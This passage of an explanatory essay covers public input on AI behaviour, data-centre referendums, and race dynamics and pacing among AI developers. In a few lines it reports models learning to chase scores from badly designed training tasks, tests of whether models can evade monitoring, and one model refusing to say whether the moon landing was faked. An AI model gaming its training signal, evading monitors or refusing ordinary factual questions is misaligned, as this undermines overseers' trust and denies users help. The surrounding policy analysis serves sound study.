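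An organiser can give everyone the same number of credits to spend instead of money, as Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives did in 2019 to choose among spending bills. That stops rich people from buying more influence. But credits show only how much someone cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot. A parent whose child cannot sleep and a person with a mild interest in parking rules may both spend all their credits on the same question, even though the parent cares much more about it.

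### Who gets a vote?

All these rules assume that somebody has already decided whose preferences count, and that decision can matter more than the choice of voting rule. If the city leaves Sam off the list of bidders, the total becomes −$20 and the restriction fails, even if Rosa and the operator bid honestly.

Much of the work on training chatbots treats the question of whose preferences count as settled. Gölz and colleagues measure the average benefit to users, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters are often an unrepresentative group of contractors, so training on their combined choices does not produce society's preferences. Replacing them with a perfect sample of users would still leave out outsiders. In the chatbot example, the neighbour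 may have the most to lose but is neither the user nor a rater. Some raters may sympathise with the neighbour, but the method does not ensure it.

Giving outsiders a vote may not be enough to protect them. Suppose a system benefits each of 1,000 users by $1 and costs each of ten outsiders $200. It does $1,000 more harm than good but wins the vote 1,000 to ten. The outsiders need a rule that accounts for the size of their losses, a limit on how much anyone may lose, or a right that the majority cannot vote away.

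A vote cannot decide who should vote, because someone would first have to choose the voters for that decision too. Korinek and Balwit propose counting everyone the system affects, but people may not know that it affects them. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that software rejected the application. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on fewer comparisons, so including everyone affected leaves more questions for some other procedure to settle.

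## What has happened when the public was asked to decide?

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in asking the public to decide. The procedure should include as many people as possible, give them an equal say and make them think carefully, but it is hard to do all three. A referendum includes everyone equally, though many voters may give the question little thought. A citizens' panel gives a few people time to think. An open consultation lets anyone write in, but well-organised groups write in more.

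Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the public helped change the algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, Americans worried that the system was unfair, for instance to the elderly. After consultations open to everyone affected, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. By their account, the process took 20 years. Public exercises about AI have been much faster, but most of those about how AI systems behave were only advisory, and the binding decisions have been about data centres.

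### Public input on chatbots

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they wrote such a list from public input.

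Participants voted on short statements and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

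A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. If 86% of each group agreed, it scored 0.74 and passed. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, it scored 0.38 and failed, although about three-quarters of all participants supported it. The process therefore protects the smaller group more than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests when it calls the process a kind of majority rule, but a minority too scattered to form its own group doesn't get this protection.

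Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models scored almost the same in mathematics and language understanding. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

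Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On a second rating the models differed by 22 points, meaning one would win about 53% of comparisons, but the paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. None of the tests directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. The exercise did not bind Anthropic, but the company later added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

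OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It then formed a team to build public feedback into its systems, The Decoder reported. In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests where the best behaviour was debatable. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political, sexual and other sensitive content.

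OpenAI's internal reviewers decided how to handle the disagreements. The company updated its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final changes matched what they meant, and it published no measurement of how the changes affected its models.

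The decision on tailored political content shows a weakness in the survey. One tailored message may suit the person who asked for it, while millions of them could harm an election. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider that harm. OpenAI's reviewers did consider it. In this case the company may have protected outsiders better than following the survey would have, but the outsiders had to rely on its judgement.

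More recent exercises include a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah, and the state programme Engaged California. Meta and Stanford University started a series of public forums that other AI companies have since joined. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) writes that organisations treated many early exercises as "nice to have" and kept them separate from their real decisions. Rose, who works at IBM and previously worked on the Meta forums, suggests a permanent public council that could oversee AI companies as well as advise them.

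### An AI mediator

AI can also help people deliberate. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure had four steps:

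1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picked the most promising ones.
3. The participants ranked these statements and privately criticised the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements, the participants ranked those, and then they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

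A round took about 15 minutes. In one experiment, 75 groups compared statements written by the machine with those written by a human mediator, and preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine beats professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

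The discussions brought people slightly closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups. The gap did not grow when participants only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase.

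The system gave people in the minority at least as much influence as their share of the participants. They made up 29% of participants on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements, then 36% on the statements revised after the criticisms.

The study also included an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no power over policy, and participants heard no expert testimony.

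Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the experiment's designers built a system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* also objects to treating agreement as the purpose of deliberation. A critique in Communications of the ACM argues that people learn what others value by arguing with them directly, which the machine prevents. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which sets out a way to judge how democratic such systems are, calls the experiment a very controlled form of deliberation.

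Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. That answers part of the criticism, but agreement inside a group doesn't show that people outside it would agree. Five robotaxi passengers could all endorse a statement in favour of overnight charging without hearing from a child kept awake by the charging. The researchers say that any real use would require choosing participants carefully. They also tested only small groups, although they think newer models could handle hundreds of people.

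### Government panels and consultations

The European Commission invites randomly chosen citizens to make recommendations before it proposes some policies. In 2023 it brought together about 150 people for three sessions on virtual worlds. They recommended that governments work closely with private companies, and some observers accused the Commission of using citizens to lend legitimacy to policies it already favoured. Random selection gives people who don't follow the subject a chance to take part, but the Commission can ignore their advice. Another EU panel ended in November 2026, too recently to have changed any law.

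In 2025 Canada's government asked the public for comments on a national AI strategy and used AI to summarise the more than 11,000 submissions it received. Such a summary can leave out the concerns of the people with the most at stake. If 200 submissions came from people living beside gas turbines, they would make up less than 2% of the total, and a list of the most common themes might not include them.

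*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhu and colleagues that language models' summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. This gives some reason to worry about Canada's summary, though it does not prove that the summary was biased. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more influence only after participants had criticised its first draft, and a consultation that omits that step gives minorities no similar opportunity to correct the summary.

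### Binding votes on data centres

On April 7, 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure requiring their approval before the city creates a large tax incremental district, which uses future growth in property-tax revenue to pay for a project's costs. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the measure as the first of its kind in the country. The vote was 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Bisnow reported that city officials had already approved a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, so the measure restricts only later projects.

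In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban on data centres. Early results showed 86% in favour (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). The developer had already abandoned the project that prompted the vote.

In April, at least 11 states were considering a pause on new data centres, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

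The largest group of votes came on November 3, when communities in ten states decided 41 local measures. Voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Ballotpedia had counted 47 decided measures for the whole year by November 4, with 46 results in favour of limits and Harwood as the only defeat (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*).

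Only some of these measures were bans. The most common type in the Midwest limited a data centre's power demand, typically to 25 megawatts. Other communities imposed pauses, some as short as 180 days, or required voters to approve large projects. One measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

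Nearly half the measures were in Ohio. Voters in Piqua banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project the year before, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Results like this may influence officials in towns that never hold a vote.

The direct effect on construction has been small so far. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Those figures predate most effects of the November votes. The limits may even help companies that already have permission, because they can charge higher rents with fewer new competitors.

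The table compares the main exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they decided | Binding? | What changed | Did outsiders have a voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Principles for a chatbot | No | An experimental model and one principle for Claude 3 | Partly, since non-users could join |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which answers they preferred | No | Some guidelines in the Model Spec | Partly, but people judged single conversations |
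| Habermas Machine assembly, 2023 | 200 UK residents | Statements on nine issues | No | Some participants' opinions | Only if they were selected |
| Canadian consultation, 2025 | Over 11,000 submissions | Comments on a national strategy | No | Advice to the government | Yes, if they wrote in |
| Port Washington, April 2026 | 4,081 voters | Public approval for large tax districts | Yes | Rules for later projects | Residents only |
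| Monterey Park, June 2026 | City voters | A ban on data centres | Yes | Rules for later projects | Residents only |
| Local measures, November 2026 | Voters in ten states | Limits in 40 of 41 cases | Yes | Mostly rules for later projects | Residents only |

Participants in the advisory exercises could discuss what AI systems should do, but companies and governments kept the final decision. Voters in the local elections had power over the data center buildings, but not over what the computers inside would be used for.

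### Kasy's case for democratic control

Kasy, the economist who argued that individual data rights cannot protect people from predictions based on other people's data, thinks that the public should decide what AI systems aim for. In *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024), he starts from the premise that an AI system maximises some measurable objective, such as clicks or profit. People want different things, so whatever the system maximises will benefit some of them and hurt others. Judging the result means deciding how much each person's gain or loss should count:

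change in social welfare = sum of (weight on each person × change in that person's welfare)

Suppose a hiring system earns a company $100 and costs ten rejected applicants $8 each. If every dollar counts equally, society gains $20. If a dollar matters twice as much to the applicants because they are poorer, society loses the equivalent of $60. We can't determine which weighting is right by making the software more accurate.

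The formula can also be used to infer the weights behind a decision. If the applicants lost $500 in total and the company still used the system, its decision would imply that a dollar of their loss counted for less than 20 cents of the company's gain. Kasy regards these inferred weights as a measure of who has power.

Control over data, computing power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the "means of prediction", currently determines who chooses the objective. He expects private companies to maximise profit, so appeals to their ethics will change little unless ethical behaviour is also profitable. Workers can pressure them by striking, journalists by exposing harm, consumers by boycotting products, and governments by taxing and regulating. Kasy also values self-determination for its own sake, and would want people to have a say even if a well-meaning company made good decisions for them.

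*The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) suggests two ways to give people a say in decisions about AI beyond national elections. One is sortition, which works like jury duty. A random sample of the people affected would meet regularly, learn about an issue and make decisions. The other is liquid democracy, in which everyone can vote on each issue or hand their vote to someone they trust, who can also pass it on.

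Sortition could be a good way to set rules for how a city's robotaxis affect the people around them. A hundred randomly chosen residents could hear from passengers, neighbours and engineers, then set limits on noise. But if 1% of residents live beside a charging lot, there is a 37% chance that the panel includes none of them (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The organisers would need to reserve seats for people living by the lot or at least hear from them. With liquid democracy, these people could all vote, but the rest of the city could outvote them.

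Kasy's argument is strongest when a system makes decisions about people who cannot avoid it, such as job applicants or defendants. It is less convincing for a spelling checker or a warehouse robot that affects hardly anyone else. Voting on every objective would take people a great deal of time, so a public body would first have to choose which systems matter enough to put to a vote.

### Should the public own AI systems?

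Democratic control is possible without public ownership, since regulators already control some of what private electricity companies do. The main argument for collective ownership is that rules cannot cover every situation, and the owner decides whatever they leave open. A public owner could also pursue unprofitable aims and share the profits widely. Private ownership of the largest models is likely to remain concentrated because building them costs so much. Kasy notes that OpenAI alone had raised $57.9 billion, and that spending on this scale has made it impossible for noncommercial groups to compete.

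But a public owner can also ignore harm to outsiders. Suppose a town's data centre earns it $10 million a year but does $4 million of harm to residents and $8 million to people in the next town. The residents come out $6 million ahead, so they would sensibly vote to keep it, although society loses $2 million. A worker-owned cooperative could have the same problem with its neighbours.

A public wealth fund that owns shares in AI companies, like the one Senator Sanders has proposed, could spread the profits from AI, but it would give outsiders no say over a particular system unless it used its shareholder votes for that purpose. It could also weaken support for limits on harm, because those limits might reduce everyone's dividend.

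Regulation could reduce some of the owners' power without changing who owns the systems. Kasy points out that social media companies deliberately stop users from connecting with people on rival platforms, whereas a phone customer can call someone on any network. If the law required platforms to connect, users could leave one that collected too much data without losing touch with their friends. This would help users more than outsiders, who don't have the option of leaving.

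### Can voters make these decisions well?

The Port Washington measure would still have led by more than 300 votes if another thousand people had voted against it, so the result is less open to the common objection that turnout in local votes is low. About 4,100 people voted there, out of around 12,000 residents. The November measures shared the ballot with national elections, which gave people other reasons to turn out.

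The places that voted were not a random sample, however. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that residents rather than officials started more than half of the November measures. People are more likely to collect signatures where opposition is strong. About 77% of voters in these contests rejected data-centre development, while a statewide Ohio poll in October found that 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The ballot results therefore probably overstate opposition among the wider public, though most people are probably still opposed.

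Voters may also misunderstand the costs. Many worry about their power bills, which new data centres can lower as well as raise. Critics say the common 25-megawatt threshold has no clear technical basis. It may also encourage developers to build several small sites, which could strain the grid as much as one large one. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

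The industry had the money to make its case. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a group that opposes data centres. Voters saw plenty of advertising but had no neutral account of the effects on their own town. A randomly chosen panel could write one before a referendum, as panels in Oregon have done for other ballot measures. The panel would have time to think the question through, and everyone would still have an equal say in the vote.

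Whoever runs an exercise can influence its result. Huang and colleagues decided which statements were irrelevant, and OpenAI chose the requests that people judged. Officials have similar power over referendums. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed an ordinance that residents had petitioned to put on the ballot, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting. Clear rules about who can start a vote, and an independent body to apply them, would make it harder for officials to influence referendums. In advisory exercises, publishing the data, as Huang and colleagues and OpenAI did, lets others check the organisers' conclusions.

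Sponsors can still ignore the advice. A company or government could promise in advance to answer every recommendation in writing and to put those with, say, 80% support to a formal vote of its board or legislature. It could still refuse, but would have to explain why. Binding every company to every survey result would be unwise, since a sample of users might approve something that seriously harms outsiders.

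The hardest objection to answer is that a local vote can move a project to another town. Suppose a data centre would be worth $50 million to its operator and customers, and would do $30 million of harm in one town or $10 million in another. If the first town refuses and the developer moves to the second, the project does $20 million less harm. If the second town is better organised and refuses first, the project moves to the first town and does $20 million more harm. If both refuse, society loses the $40 million net benefit of building in the second town. Voters in each town have good reason to refuse, because they would bear the harm and receive none of the $50 million.

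An offer of $15 million would leave the second town better off and still be worthwhile for the developer. Port Washington's rule allows such a bargain, since residents can approve a later project if they like its terms. A permanent ban like Monterey Park's prevents one unless the city votes again. Neither kind of vote protects people beyond the town's borders, who have to rely on state or national rules.

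## Who can restrain AI deployment when companies and countries compete?

If a town rejects a data centre, the company may simply build it in the next town. An AI developer that slows down may likewise just lose customers to a faster rival. Speed creates an externality because a developer keeps most of the gain from being first, while everyone shares the risk from rushed systems.

Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, each earns $50 billion. If only one speeds up by cutting back on testing, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. Each developer that speeds up also costs both of them $20 billion in expected harm, through the chance of a disaster that would ruin the industry. The table shows what each has left.

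| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | A $50 billion, B $50 billion | A $0, B $60 billion |
| **A goes fast** | A $60 billion, B $0 | A $10 billion, B $10 billion |

A is $10 billion better off going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go fast and end up with $10 billion each, although they could have had $50 billion each if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company ignores the harm its speed does to the other, as the owners in Pinter's model ignored their effect on the common risk.

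The table leaves out harm to everyone else. If each fast developer also does $100 billion of expected harm to outsiders, neither company counts that harm when choosing its pace. An agreement between the two would protect outsiders only as far as the companies' own interests required.

### More rivals, more information, more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a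 disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each team chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if this is above 1. A little more safety benefits a team in proportion to its chance of winning, which is 1/n. The chance of winning that it gives up in return does not depend on n, so extra rivals make precautions a worse bargain.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the model.

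| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. Wide leads don't offset the danger of narrow ones, because a leader can't be more than fully safe however far ahead it is. If capability counts for less (μ = 1), learning about rivals doesn't change the average risk.

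An extra team can also reduce the risk slightly when enmity is low. With μ = 1, e = 0.1 and teams that know only their own capability, a third team lowers the risk from about 39% to 38%, because the winner is likely to be more capable and can take more care and still win. The model covers a single race for one prize, and the teams can't make agreements, so its percentages are not estimates for today's companies.

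### When each would slow down if the other did

A small change to the first example removes the temptation to cheat. Suppose a developer that goes fast alone earns only $60 billion instead of $80 billion, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product. After subtracting the expected harm, it is left with $40 billion, which is less than the $50 billion it gets if both go slow. But if its rival goes fast, it still does better by going fast. With these numbers, each developer will slow down if it believes there is a more than 50% chance that the other will.

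This is an assurance game. Trustworthy information could be enough to solve it, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties or rewards as well.

AI companies often talk as if they were in an assurance game. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter in 2026 asking for tools to slow down, or "pace", automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing across the industry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

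Such statements are weak evidence, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to slow down. Company policies are stronger evidence. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. An earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Conditional promises like these make sense in an assurance game, but they restrain nobody until each company can check on the others.

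### What two companies did alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

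The effect on the frontier is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If it did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the AI Futures Project's model implies a delay of about two weeks in the full automation of that research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months. He had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay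 ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the same AI Futures model, so their result does not independently confirm these estimates.

Even a complete stop by only one company would have a limited effect. If the next company is two months behind and keeps going at the same speed, it will build a similar system two months later.

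Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The blog still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution.

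Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, despite the competitive disadvantage. Rodriguez reports that outside testers afterwards could not tell whether the new model, Astra, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The pause shows that a company will sometimes give up a few weeks without a promise from its rivals to do the same, but not that it will wait until independent testers are satisfied.

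Both companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### A shared limit needs a shared measure

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, together with other tests.

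Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

perplexity = e^loss

where the loss is the average of −ln(p), and p is the probability the model gave to the word (or fragment of a word) that actually came next. If p is always one-quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower figure means better prediction.

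Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected four days later that a model can become much more capable without any change in its loss. He explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. The table shows his comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on a general capability index, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

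| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and waiting periods.

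Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's frontier law. Perplexity at least reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. An evaluator with access to a pretrained model could also check its loss on a secret text, which is easier than checking a company's account of its own schedule.

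OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, such knowledge can increase the danger. An auditor who reported only whether each company was within the limit could provide assurance without revealing who was ahead.

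### Why rivals cannot simply agree

An agreement among rival AI companies to delay their products could violate America's Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

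Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. If the accusation was right, their agreement exposed the public to more air pollution.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when an AI model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting a safety threshold. The pauses could be voluntary, contractual, controlled by a shared auditor or compulsory. Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as a major obstacle to the scheme.

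Pachocki's proposal may reduce the legal risk because each company would adopt the limits individually, and parallel decisions are not by themselves an agreement. For the same reason, pricing programs can keep prices high without breaking the law. But without an agreement, a company can drop its limits at any time. Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint pause, though its answer would not stop private lawsuits. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem because companies would not need to agree with one another.

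### Safety as a global public good

A lower chance of an AI disaster is a global public good, so each country and company has a reason to free ride.

Restraint is especially vulnerable to hold-outs. Suppose each of ten developers has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 1% chance if it is careless. If all ten are careful, the total risk is about 1% a year. One careless developer raises it to 1.9%, contributing more risk than the other nine combined. Safety research is less vulnerable because one laboratory can publish a method that everyone uses.

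The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, shows that countries can agree on restraint even when they compete. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) helps explain why they did. American officials estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing skin cancer. Even acting alone would have brought the country almost $1.4 trillion in benefits. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits.

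The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund later paid poorer countries' extra costs. Once many countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. The 2015 Paris climate agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

| Condition | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone | A few developers who depend on a few chip makers |
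| Substitutes | Affordable | Improving, but costly to adopt everywhere | None with the same commercial and military value |
| Benefit of acting alone | Large for the United States | Small for most countries | Limited by the lead over rivals |
| Outside checks | Air samples | Fuel records and satellites | Large data centres are visible, but what they train is not |
| Penalty for staying out | Lost trade | Little | Possibly lost access to chips |
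| Agreement about the harm | Strong | Strong among scientists | Disputed |

AI has few suppliers, as CFCs did, but restraining it would require users to give up a lot, as with fossil fuels. Military rivalry makes restraint harder still. The success of an AI treaty could depend on verification. In 2018, scientists noticed that the amount of one CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the illegal production to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, so proposals for an AI treaty rely on locating large stocks of chips and monitoring their use.

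### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies' side of the bargain was to press ahead and "police yourselves", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

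The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The plan combines talks with continued controls on chip exports, which gives China a reason to doubt that the restraint would be mutual.

The US and Chinese governments have made some progress on accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident or prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not limit what either country builds. China is also setting up a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

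The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The Assembly asked the panel to summarise the evidence every year without recommending particular policies, and to have its first report ready for a meeting in Geneva that July. Such reports could narrow the disagreement about harm. But the UN's climate panel has published assessments since 1990, and global emissions have risen for most of that time.

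The United States could slow its own companies without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would therefore have less to learn from. Restrictions on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

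Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause first and negotiate afterwards, resuming slowly if China refused. If safety requires only a few extra months, domestic rules may be enough, but political support could still be a problem. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them willing to slow down, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

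### The case against restraint

Slowing down would delay AI's benefits even if every rival joined in. Fist and Khan mention new cures and abundant robotic labour among those benefits. If the benefits were worth $1 trillion a year, a six-month delay would cost $500 billion, and would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that reduction, so people who agree about the benefits can still disagree about a pause.

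Existing models would remain available during a pause on new frontier models. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine, and Semafor likewise expects them to support years of growth. These benefits would reduce the harm from a delay, but a patient whose cure depends on a better model would still wait longer.

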